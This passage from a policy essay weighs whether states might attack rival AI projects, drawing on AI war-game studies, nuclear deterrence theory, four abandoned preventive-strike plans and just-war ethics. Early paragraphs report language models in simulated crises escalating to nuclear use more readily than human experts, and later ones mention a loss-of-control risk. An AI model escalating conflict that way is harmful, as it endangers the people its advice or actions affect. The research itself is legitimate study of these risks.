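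Some of his other conclusions rest on very few games. He infers that high credibility on both sides can speed up a war, because two copies of Claude that rated each other as highly credible reached nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished their game by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible, and their game ran the full 40 turns. The paper is also inconsistent about GPT-5.2's two all-out wars, which the main text attributes to the accident rule and some footnotes describe as choices.

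Games with AI players have given different results. War on the Rocks describes a crisis over a disputed border in which AI players set their own aims and avoided war, and avoided it again after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. *AI as Strategist* (2026) reports experiments in which models that understood the risk of escalation still got drawn into it. It also warns that people may be unable to keep up if AI agents trade dozens of moves a day.

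Neither the exercises nor the games can show how often a real leader would escalate. RAND's participants and the language models faced no real consequences, and the models were playing assigned roles, including a leader whom Payne's instructions described as unpredictable. Payne cites earlier research in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis by making concessions, which Payne's models never did.

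### Weaker nuclear states and Taiwan

Other nuclear powers might react to an AI race between the United States and China even if neither country threatened them. With fewer weapons and less money to protect them, they have more reason to fear that a superpower's AI could find and destroy their arsenals. Rendall and colleagues argue that, even if unfounded, this fear could make states quick to fire in a crisis. They also think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

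In September 2022, North Korea adopted a law requiring its nuclear forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command of those forces. Outsiders do not know whether it has built a system to do this. But if an American cyberattack on a North Korean data centre also cut off a military network, it could set off a response that neither government wanted.

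An American president who bombed a Chinese data centre would have to expect China to retaliate against Taiwan, which it claims and has forces near. Kennedy faced a similar risk in 1962, when he feared that the Soviet Union would respond to an attack on Cuba by moving against Berlin. Taiwan is a more tempting target than Berlin was because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a Chinese blockade would cut off the hardware that American companies need to rebuild or expand.

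A war could also come first and lead to attacks on AI. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry for reasons unrelated to AGI. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend the island and deliberately does not say whether it would, so in a crisis Chinese leaders would have to guess how it would respond. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make such a crisis more likely to end in war.

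### Would nuclear deterrence survive advanced AI?

Fearon argues that a country with nuclear weapons would remain safe from a rival with superintelligence. If he is right, all of these fears are weaker. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflicts before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a richer one. A country that used AGI to become enormously wealthy still could not conquer China.

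To escape this situation, it would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks AGI could do neither. A disarming attack depends on thousands of things going right, and nobody can rehearse it. Suppose the enemy has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. With 99.9 percent reliability, it rises to 82 percent, which still leaves an almost one-in-five chance of losing a city.

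The enemy can also respond as it sees the danger growing. It can add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If the attacker's missile defences became perfect, the enemy could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

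Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They argue that a threat may be hard to imagine without being improbable, and compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and claims that the logic of mutual destruction no longer holds when the winner of the race could keep its lead almost for ever. Fearon admits he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. But he thinks that if people may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, the only policy that would make sense is destroying all such research everywhere.

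His argument is stronger for the period when a government would have to decide whether to attack. The rival would not yet have superintelligence, and even a very good plan for disarming its enemies would need factories, weapons and trained people. A threatened country would have some time to protect its arsenal, and doing so would be much safer than bombing a data centre. The argument also gives a second reason not to attack. Weapons that can survive a superintelligence can certainly survive the loss of a few data centres, and the victim could use them to retaliate.

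Fearon's reasoning would restrain leaders only if they believed it. Mueller stresses that their expectations matter more than what the technology can do. Delaney estimated a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence. If Fearon's reasoning persuaded Chinese leaders enough to halve that figure, the estimated chance of a serious Chinese attack on American projects would fall from 42 to 21 percent. The reasoning is much less reassuring to a government that expects its rival to lose control of the system, because the threat of retaliation might not deter an uncontrolled AI. Fearon says he has no considered view on that danger.

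## Why governments have abandoned such plans

A state that fears a rival's future weapons may have reason to attack even if the rival honestly promises not to misuse them, because nothing will force the rival to keep its promise once it has the weapons. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It gives governments a rational motive for preventive war, and several have planned one for this reason. Between 1945 and 1994 the United States considered attacking three countries, and the Soviet Union one, to keep them from acquiring nuclear weapons or building up an arsenal, but neither carried out any of these attacks.

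### The promise a rising state cannot keep

James Fearon argued in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war destroys things both sides value, two governments that agree on who would probably win should prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. He gave two main reasons why they might fight anyway. They may disagree about who would win, because each has reason to hide or exaggerate what it knows about its own forces. Or they may be unable to trust each other to keep to a settlement, which is known as the commitment problem.

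Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Today the stronger state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war, so it expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting, and the weaker state expects 30 − 10 = 20. Any peaceful division that leaves the stronger state with between 60 and 80 is better for both than war.

Now suppose the weaker state is about to get a weapon that will raise its chance of winning to 80 percent. The other state will then expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from a war, so the rising state could demand 90 and probably get it. Even a generous settlement would leave the declining state with no more than 30. The rising state would gladly promise today to accept 30 forever, since that is better than being attacked. But it will be able to break that promise once it has the weapon. The declining state knows this, so it does better to fight now,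 while it can still expect 60 from a war.

The result depends on how far power shifts and how much a war costs. If the new weapon would raise the rising state's chance of winning only from 30 to 35 percent, the declining state can expect to keep between 55 and 75 by waiting, which on average is better than fighting today. If a war would cost each side 80, as a nuclear war might, fighting today is worth 70 − 80 = −10 to the declining state, which is worse than giving up everything.

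Delaney thinks that superintelligence creates an especially severe version of this problem. A country that breaks a treaty today may lose trade and allies, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining such an advantage. This is frightening because the leading country cannot guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave others alone. If it could, other countries would much rather accept its superintelligence than risk a nuclear war. One reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10 percent, because nuclear forces would be so hard to neutralise.

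### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs until August 1949, and some Americans wanted to act before it lost that advantage. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unallied country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Bertrand Russell was soon arguing for an ultimatum to the Soviet Union. Such proposals became more open after the first Soviet test. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that Americans should be willing to start a war to secure peace, which would make them "aggressors for peace". A few days later, the air force suspended the head of its war college for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. President Truman disowned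 Matthews's speech and said in a broadcast to the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

His officials had already considered the idea in secret. In April 1950 a group from the State and Defense Departments, led by Paul Nitze, finished a policy paper called *NSC 68*. It compared four courses: carrying on as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and rapidly building up the strength of the non-communist world. *NSC 68* took the case for war seriously. Supporters of war believed that the Soviet Union was in effect already at war with the West, and some added that democracies might never mobilise properly without a war. The paper called the second argument powerful in the light of history.

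NSC-68, a 1950 US policy paper, rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union mainly on the grounds that it probably would not work. It estimated that an atomic attack would do great damage but would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The long war that followed would destroy much of what the United States wanted to protect. The paper also argued that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Many Americans, and even more western Europeans, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a decent international order afterwards. The paper made one exception, for preemption, meaning a strike against an attack that was demonstrably on its way or about to come.

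The drafters expected Soviet atomic strength to create a disastrous situation by about 1954 if nothing changed. They recommended the fourth course, a military and economic build-up that would push that date back. American military spending more than tripled over the next few years, partly because the Korean War broke out two months after they finished the paper.

The idea of preventive war returned when the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. The next month, in a memorandum to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the option of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet thermonuclear threat became serious. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that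 this was contrary to the country's founding principles. In August Eisenhower told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war, and a policy paper at the end of the year said that the United States and its allies must reject the idea.

By then the Soviet Union could hit back with its own atomic bombs, and the build-up had given Eisenhower something else to rely on. The Soviet Union later became able to destroy every large American city. The two countries came close to war over Cuba in 1962 but never fought each other directly on a large scale.

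### China, 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s", according to an adviser. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) gives the fullest account of his government's response, based on declassified documents. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, recalled in 1964 that Kennedy used to think out loud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's few nuclear facilities. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed such discussions as talk without serious planning. The documents show that officials did plan, though historians still disagree about how close Kennedy was to wanting a strike.

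Nitze, by then at the Pentagon, asked the Joint Chiefs in February 1963 how China could be made to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. They replied in April with options ranging from propaganda through sabotage, blockade and air attack to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Even General Curtis LeMay, a known hawk who signed the covering memorandum, called overt force unrealistic. China might not honor a treaty it signed under pressure, and the United States faced a strong prospect of retaliation and escalation if it acted alone. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the confrontation escalated or China quickly backed down.

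Kennedy therefore tried to recruit Moscow, which had quarrelled with Beijing and cut off its nuclear aid. In July 1963 he told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because the countries without nuclear weapons shouted loudest.

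Two months later the Nationalist government on Taiwan proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to sites that deep inside China without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by exiles, which he thought had been based more on hope than on realistic appraisal. Planning continued, and in December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for an air attack with conventional bombs. It required so many flights that the Chiefs suggested considering a nuclear attack on the same targets.

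Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was the first civilian official to work out what a Chinese bomb would change, in a study that circulated in October 1963. He concluded that it would not alter the balance of power in Asia for the foreseeable future. Because the United States could destroy China and was out of its reach, he thought Chinese leaders would be very unlikely to use a nuclear weapon first unless their own territory was under serious attack. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Johnson thought a bomb would have direct military value for China in deterring attacks on its territory. He expected the harm to be mainly political, because neighbouring countries might try harder to please Beijing, and he thought American reassurances could limit that.

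In his second study, in April 1964, Johnson examined the attack itself. American intelligence might not have found all the targets. A successful attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground behind better air defences. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Other countries would accuse the United States of racism, or of refusing to accept that communist China was a major power. Johnson also listed real advantages, above all that India and perhaps Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs. But he did not think the threat justified such serious political damage or military risks.

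Bundy thought the State Department was playing down the danger. But by then Lyndon Johnson was president and was running for election as the peace candidate. On 15 September 1964 his senior advisers decided that a Chinese test was preferable to "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson agreed the same day. Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador again, and the ambassador replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

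American intelligence had made two mistakes that would have mattered in an attack. In late August, the official estimate put the test after the end of the year. Analysts had also assumed that China's bomb would use plutonium, so they had concentrated on a suspected reactor at Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that had been producing suitable material since January. Robert Johnson had been led to believe that this plant might never be finished.

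China later behaved largely as he had forecast. It promised on the day of the test never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 1972 President Nixon went to Beijing to seek better relations. The advantage he had hoped an attack might bring was also real, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974, partly because of China, and Pakistan followed.

### The Soviet soundings of 1969

In August 1969, five years after Moscow refused to discuss attacking China's nuclear sites, Boris Davydov of the Soviet embassy in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if Moscow attacked them. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri river that March, and had fought again in Central Asia a few days before the lunch. Davydov suggested that an attack would end the Chinese nuclear threat and discredit Mao Zedong. Around the same time, Soviet officials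 were asking foreign communist parties how they would react. In September a Soviet journalist with KGB ties published an article in a London newspaper that discussed a possible strike.

It is unclear who in Moscow really wanted to attack China. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, favoured a massive nuclear attack, and that other officers warned of an endless war against a vast population. No document yet published shows that the leadership decided to attack. Moscow may have meant its soundings to frighten China into negotiating, and the historian Michael Gerson concluded in 2010 that they helped to do so.

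Washington did not encourage a Soviet strike. Nixon had told his advisers in August that the United States could not let China be smashed in a war with the Soviet Union, and in September the State Department said publicly that it would be deeply concerned if the conflict escalated. China already had a few nuclear weapons and had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, so if a strike missed some of them, China could have destroyed a Soviet city in return. On 11 September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport, and talks on the border began the next month.

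The Soviet threat may have worked, but it had serious drawbacks. Chinese leaders were frightened enough to leave Beijing that October, and their fear helped push them towards the United States. The Soviet Union then had to keep a very large army on the Chinese border for two decades.

### North Korea, 1994

In May 1994 North Korea began removing spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without proper international inspection. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. Defence Secretary William Perry ordered a plan to destroy the site with conventional weapons, and was confident this could be done without spreading radioactive material. Brent Scowcroft, the previous president's national security adviser, and his former colleague Arnold Kanter publicly argued for a strike unless North Korea gave inspectors full access.

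Hitting the buildings would have been easier than fighting the war that would probably have followed. Perry and his former aide Ashton Carter wrote in 2002 that the government had also planned to mobilise hundreds of thousands of American troops for such a war. North Korea had thousands of guns within range of Seoul. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer, commanders told President Clinton that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. A strike might also have missed any plutonium that North Korea had separated earlier and hidden. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, later claimed to have told Clinton that he would not let a single South Korean soldier take part.

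Perry preferred sanctions and did not recommend the strike. He also wanted reinforcements in case North Korea responded to sanctions with force, as it had threatened. On 16 June, while Clinton and his advisers were discussing how many troops to send, former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il-sung, North Korea's leader, was willing to freeze the programme. In October the two governments signed an agreement under which North Korea would stop producing plutonium in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs.

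The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years. The agreement broke down in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Clinton had avoided a terrible war and delayed North Korea's bomb for longer than Robert Johnson had expected bombing to delay China's.

### What the four cases have in common

| | Soviet Union, to 1954 | China, 1963–64 | China, 1969 | North Korea, 1994 |
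|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful feasibility | Atomic attack would not force a surrender | Unknown targets, and a gain of only four or five years | Some weapons might survive | Buildings easy to hit, but hidden plutonium might survive |
| Feared retaliation | Invasion of western Europe, later atomic attack | Attacks on Taiwan or US bases | Long war, perhaps a nuclear strike | Bombardment of Seoul |
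| Refusal by allies or partners | Officials expected many Europeans to object | Soviet Union refused twice | United States gave no support | South Korea opposed, by its president's account |
| Milder reading of the rival | No | Yes, in the State Department | No clear evidence | Only once Kim offered a freeze |
| Moral or democratic objection | Strong | Some, and an election was near | No clear evidence | Minor |
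| Alternative on offer | Military build-up | Reassuring neighbours and living with the bomb | Border talks | Negotiated freeze |
| Window closing | Soviet bomb in 1949, thermonuclear test in 1953 | Test in October 1964 | China already armed | Fuel already out of the reactor |

Most of these conditions change a number in the bargaining example. Doubts about feasibility reduce what a state can expect to gain by fighting now, and fear of retaliation increases what it expects to lose. A milder view of the rival makes the coming shift in power look smaller. An acceptable alternative makes waiting less bad. NSC 68 also counted moral objections against fighting, and insisted that they were no less weighty for being hard to measure.

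The risk of retaliation and the availability of an alternative appear in every column, which suggests that they matter most. But all four governments held back, so testing this also requires looking at attacks that went ahead. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 although lasting success was doubtful and other governments had refused to help, but Iraq could do little in return and Begin believed he had run out of alternatives.

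In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps made a broader comparison, covering states that attacked a nuclear programme between 1941 and 2000 and states that only considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had fought the other country before, when that country was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. They also found that fear of retaliation made little difference. This need not contradict the table, which is about what stops a government at the last moment, after it has started planning.

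All three warning signs apply to China. Its troops fought American troops in Korea, it is an autocracy, and its government disagrees with Washington about a great deal. These signs make it unsurprising that American analysts are discussing strikes on Chinese AI, but the same signs were present in 1963 and the United States did not attack China.

### Leaders who saw the same programme differently

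Rachel Whitlark argues in *All Options on the Table* (2021) that the decision whether to launch a preventive attack depends heavily on who is in office. Leaders take office with beliefs about how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is and whether a particular enemy can be deterred, and these beliefs shape how they read the intelligence. A leader who thinks a hostile regime with a bomb will be uncontrollable seriously considers an attack, while another may think the country can live with the same regime.

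China is a useful case because Kennedy and Johnson faced the same nuclear programme less than a year apart, with mostly the same advisers. Kennedy called a nuclear China intolerable and kept asking for options, while Johnson let the test happen. By September 1964, however, Johnson also had the State Department's second study, more evidence that Moscow would not help, and an election seven weeks away, so Kennedy might have made the same decision in his place. Still, their different views of a nuclear China seem to have mattered. Bundy, who served both men, could not get Johnson to share his alarm.

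These four cases are a problem for anyone who wants to bind a government in advance, because in each one the government learned something important late and was free to change its mind. Robert Johnson's analysis reached the White House six months before the Chinese test, and Carter telephoned during the meeting about reinforcements. If Kennedy had publicly committed the United States to stopping a Chinese bomb, his successor would have had to choose in 1964 between an attack that his advisers thought unwise and a humiliating retreat.

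China seems unlikely to have given up if Kennedy had bound himself, though supporters of pre-commitment can answer that it might have. American threats were among Mao's reasons for wanting the bomb. Burr and Richelson report that he ordered a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. They add that a second crisis in 1958 and the deployment of American nuclear weapons on Taiwan convinced him he had been right.

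### Restraint that was not always safe

The four decisions not to attack look good in hindsight, partly because no nuclear war followed. That may have been partly luck, as may the peace that followed Russell's warnings. If each decision had carried a 15 percent chance of a later catastrophe, the chance of avoiding all four would still have been 0.85⁴, or about 52 percent.

Restraint also had bad consequences. North Korea now has dozens of nuclear weapons, and attacking it would be much more dangerous than it would have been in 1994. The attacks might have had even worse consequences, and Robert Johnson had sound reasons to expect this, given the information he had. But nobody can observe the wars that did not happen, and someone who believes that a particular rival could never be deterred can reasonably argue that the Soviet and Chinese cases do not prove them wrong.

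Rendall and colleagues also point out that states afraid of a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars. Germany in 1914 is a standard, though disputed, example. A selection of four abandoned plans can show how governments decide against an attack, but not how often they do so.

### Would the same reasons apply to AI?

In the working-paper version of their RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identified the variables that create pressure for a preventive war over AI and used three scenarios to analyse how one might come about. They concluded that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms.

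The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion. Clark (2025) quotes its four main variables in his AI newsletter (*Import AI 430*): what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well the available forms of attack would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three closely match the bargaining example. The fourth matters because a government that expects to fight eventually will not see the cost of war as a reason to wait.

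According to the study, the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the leading country to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a government that is behind has time to catch up. Like Mazarr, the researchers recommend dispersing and hardening data centres.

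They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Although the state without AGI has more to fear, a state that already has it knows that AGI is possible and can see what it does. It may also have better tools for an attack and better protection against retaliation. A state that is behind would have to start a war against a stronger opponent over something that does not yet exist. If this is right, the first country to get AGI, which as of late 2026 would probably be the United States, might not become less aggressive once it has it. An American success would then make Stokes's exercise about stopping China more relevant.

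The nuclear record is mainly evidence about how a country that is ahead would act. In all four abandoned plans, the government considering an attack already had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop a rival from getting them or building more. The United States had a monopoly until 1949 and did not attack to keep it, which offers some reassurance about what a leader in AI would do. The record offers much less guidance about a country in China's position, which might have to decide whether to attack a rival that was about to take a permanent lead.

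Several of the old reasons for restraint are stronger for AI. Bombing data centres would delay a rival by about the four or five years that Robert Johnson expected in China, or by less. Retaliation would be far worse, since neither China in 1964 nor North Korea in 1994 could destroy American cities. Governments also have alternatives, including chip controls, talks and better protection for their own nuclear forces.

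Whether the nuclear cases are a good guide to AI depends mostly on whether a superintelligent rival could still be deterred, which Fearon believes and Delaney doubts. A Chinese bomb made China harder to attack but didn't let it dominate anyone, and the United States could deter China afterwards as it had deterred the Soviet Union. People who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage think such deterrence would no longer be possible. In the bargaining example, the declining state would be left with nothing.

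Rendall and colleagues also think war may be unlikely because superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and policymakers with no experience of it will probably dismiss it as science fiction. They add that the same complacency could lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. This complacency may not last. President Trump already says that whoever wins AI wins, although he may not mean that the loser would be defenceless. They also note that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments could each believe they are ahead and go to war expecting to win, which is Fearon's other cause of war.

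Clark concludes from the RAND study that explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack. The 1963 debate over China suggests that the effect depends on what leaders are told. Kennedy was alarmed before anyone had given him a careful account of what a Chinese bomb would do, and the officials who read such an account became less interested in attacking. A similar study of Chinese AI would have to cover how much power would shift, how quickly, and what the United States could do about it afterwards. Its findings might not be reassuring, but the exercise that Stokes recommends would be premature without them.

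## Do morality and law forbid a preventive attack?

The American officials who rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union in 1950 thought it would be wrong as well as unlikely to work. Most just-war theorists, who study when and how it is permissible to fight, would agree. But just-war theory deals mainly with states that intend to harm each other, and an AI project might endanger everyone even if its builders mean no harm.

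### What the target has done

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped the modern debate. Walzer argued that a state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. A rival that is merely getting stronger does not meet these conditions.

Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, compares states to individuals. You may hit someone who has begun to swing at you, but not someone you only expect to attack you one day. A court can punish a conspiracy or an attempted crime, but only if the accused has acted on the intention.

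David Luban, a professor of law and philosophy at Georgetown University, relies more on consequences. In *Preventive War* (2004) he grants that fighting now may sometimes be better than fighting later, but he thinks a general permission to act on that belief would lead to what Walzer called "innumerable and fruitless wars", so states should not have one. States build weapons, form alliances and move troops all the time, and any of these could become grounds for war. Leaders would be guessing about distant threats, which even reasonable people disagree about, and fear would make their judgment worse. If two rivals both had permission to attack, that alone would make them more dangerous to each other and give each a better excuse to attack. Dishonest governments could also exaggerate threats, but Luban gives this less weight because his other objections apply even to honest ones.

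Luban tests a rule by asking what would happen if most states mostly followed it. In 2026, a rule that let a state bomb any rival about to gain a decisive lead in AI would mainly permit China to bomb the United States.

Luban does allow preventive attacks on rogue states, which he defines as states with a militaristic ideology, a history of violence and a growing ability to threaten others. He thinks only the likely victim may attack, so an Iraqi nuclear programme might have justified a war by Iran or Israel, but not by the United States. Shue (2005) nevertheless read Luban as largely defending the Bush administration's policy. China last fought a major war in 1979 and fits Luban's description of a rogue state poorly, while North Korea, Yudkowsky's example, fits it better.

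Luban also excludes economic threats. Japan depended on imports that the American navy could cut off, so a rule that covered such threats would have justified the attack on Pearl Harbor. Under Luban's rule, a government therefore could not justify an attack if it expected a rival's AGI only to make its country relatively poorer.

He also does not allow a government to call a threat imminent by adding up small risks over time. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent a year, the cumulative chance passes 80 percent after a little over 15 years, but a rival with a 10 percent chance of attacking this year probably has no intention of attacking. The same objection applies to using an estimate of AI risk over the rest of the century to justify bombing a data centre now.

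Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, doubts that just-war theory bans preventive war absolutely, and thinks whether such a war is justified depends heavily on what the attacker can know. That view offers little justification for an attack by a government whose alarms about a rival's AI would mostly be false.

### A dangerous project with no hostile aim

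Suppose a foreign company is building a system that it hopes will cure diseases. Nobody there wants to hurt anyone, but there is a 10 percent chance that the company will lose control of the system and everyone will die. Walzer's conditions do not cover this case because they require an intent to injure, and Luban's exception for rogue states does not cover it either.

Luban considered a similar argument for preventive war over unintended harm, but limited his exception to deliberate armed attack. This limit may seem arbitrary, because a neighbouring country's toxic waste can kill people, as can terrorists whom that country sponsors. But if unintended harm counted, other states could attack any country that chose to emit large amounts of greenhouse gases, which Luban found unacceptable.

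Unlike greenhouse gases, the AI project might kill everyone, and quickly. Someone could propose a narrow rule that allows an attack only when the possible harm is extreme and the evidence is strong. But the evidence about climate change is far stronger than the evidence about any particular AI project. A rule that excludes emissions because they are less harmful might also exclude the AI project for lack of evidence.

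The philosopher Jeff McMahan offers a different way to justify an attack. In his sense, people are liable to be attacked if they have lost their right not to be attacked through something they did. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan imagines a careful driver on her way to the cinema whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill her, even though she is not to blame, because she chose to drive knowing that it carried a small risk of killing someone innocent.

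AI developers have chosen a riskier activity than driving, and the 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests that many of them know it. If the driver is liable, the people who build such a system may be too. But the driver's car is already out of control, and either she or the pedestrian must die. A preventive attack on an AI project is more like killing her before she starts driving, when somebody could still stop her by taking away her keys.

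An air strike would also kill the wrong people. McMahan raises this problem about soldiers, whom a preventive war kills at their bases while the leaders who planned the aggression usually survive. He thinks soldiers can still be liable to attack if they chose to join and would probably obey an order to fight. Engineers who chose to work on a dangerous system are in a roughly similar position, but the building's cleaners and neighbours are not. If working on such a system makes engineers liable, the attacker's own engineers may be liable too.

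### Killing people who are not liable

People who are not liable keep their right not to be killed, so an attack that kills them can be justified only if it is necessary to prevent a much greater evil. McMahan points out that the deaths in a preventive war are virtually certain, while the harm it prevents is speculative. He concludes that only a nearly apocalyptic harm could outweigh those deaths, so preventive war would rarely, if ever, be justified on this basis. An AI system that might kill everyone is one of the few threats that could qualify.

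Walzer had already allowed that a "supreme emergency" might override the ban on attacking civilians. He thought Britain faced one when it began bombing German cities, because a Nazi victory was close and would have been an immeasurable evil. He thought the excuse had expired by the time of the heaviest bombing, when Britain was no longer in danger of losing, and he rejected it for Hiroshima. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that Walzer was biased towards states. If a state may kill civilians to save itself from destruction, other groups facing destruction can claim the same right, and the ban then protects very few people.

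This objection has less force when all of humanity is in danger. But Walzer required the danger to be imminent, and he was writing about how to fight a war that had already begun. A government would be stretching his exception if it cited it to justify starting a war over a system that does not yet exist. The attack would also have to do more than delay the project.

Threshold deontologists believe that some acts, such as killing the innocent, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, unless the stakes are high enough. A government with this view can still use the casualty formula, but the attack must do better than break even. In the original example, the attack broke even if the chance of catastrophe was about 3 percent. If the attack has to save ten lives for each one it takes, that chance has to be about 31 percent. If it has to save more than 32 lives for each one it takes,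 even a government certain of catastrophe should not attack, because the attack removes only a tenth of the risk.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objected that any such threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is a thousand lives, killing one innocent person is wrong when it would save 999 others but right when it would save one more. Defenders can answer that many sensible distinctions have vague boundaries. That reply works for cases far from the boundary, but estimates of AI risk are so uncertain that nobody can tell where a preventive attack would fall.

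Others think that no number of lives saved can justify killing innocent people. The usual objection is that this would require letting everyone die, including the people whose rights are at stake. The objection is strong if catastrophe is certain, because the people killed in the attack would have died anyway. It is weaker if the chance of catastrophe is 3 percent, because a cleaner at the data centre would probably have lived, and the attack kills her to reduce a small risk to everyone else.

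### Is it wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do?

A government might accept all this and still want to make the threat, hoping never to carry it out. Many people believe it is wrong to intend an act one knows to be wrong. Kavka called this the wrongful intentions principle and argued that deterrence is an exception. Intending a murder is normally bad because it makes the murder more likely. A deterrent intention is conditional, and its purpose is to prevent the situation in which anyone would act on it.

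In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued that someone who sincerely threatens to destroy a city has already chosen to kill innocent people if certain conditions arise, even while hoping those conditions never arise. They did not think bluffing solved the problem, because a nuclear deterrent needs many officers and officials who are prepared to carry out the threat. They concluded that the West should give up its nuclear deterrent even if the Soviet Union kept its own, and accepted that this might lead to Soviet domination of the West.

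Walzer was uneasy with deterrence but accepted it. "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it," he wrote (quoted in Hendrickson, *In Defense of Realism*). He thought carrying out the threat would be so terrible that making it seemed defensible by comparison.

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez wrote about threats to kill civilians deliberately. A threat to bomb a data centre is different, because the attacker would prefer the building to be empty. Their argument applies fully only to the most extreme threats, such as those against cities, but it also covers a threat to start any unjust war if the government means to carry it out.

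Kavka's defence is more persuasive for a leader who has only resolved to attack than for one who has bound herself to do so. The first leader can still decide not to attack if the threat fails, but the second may have given standing orders or built an automatic system to prevent such a change of mind. Because she has arranged the attack as well as threatened it, she shares responsibility if it happens, and her decision is defensible only if the threat is very likely to work. She is also responsible for anyone killed because of a false alarm.

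### When may a state strike first?

The United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The Council can authorise force against a threat to the peace, even a distant one. Lawyers disagree about whether a state acting without that authorisation must wait until an attack has begun.

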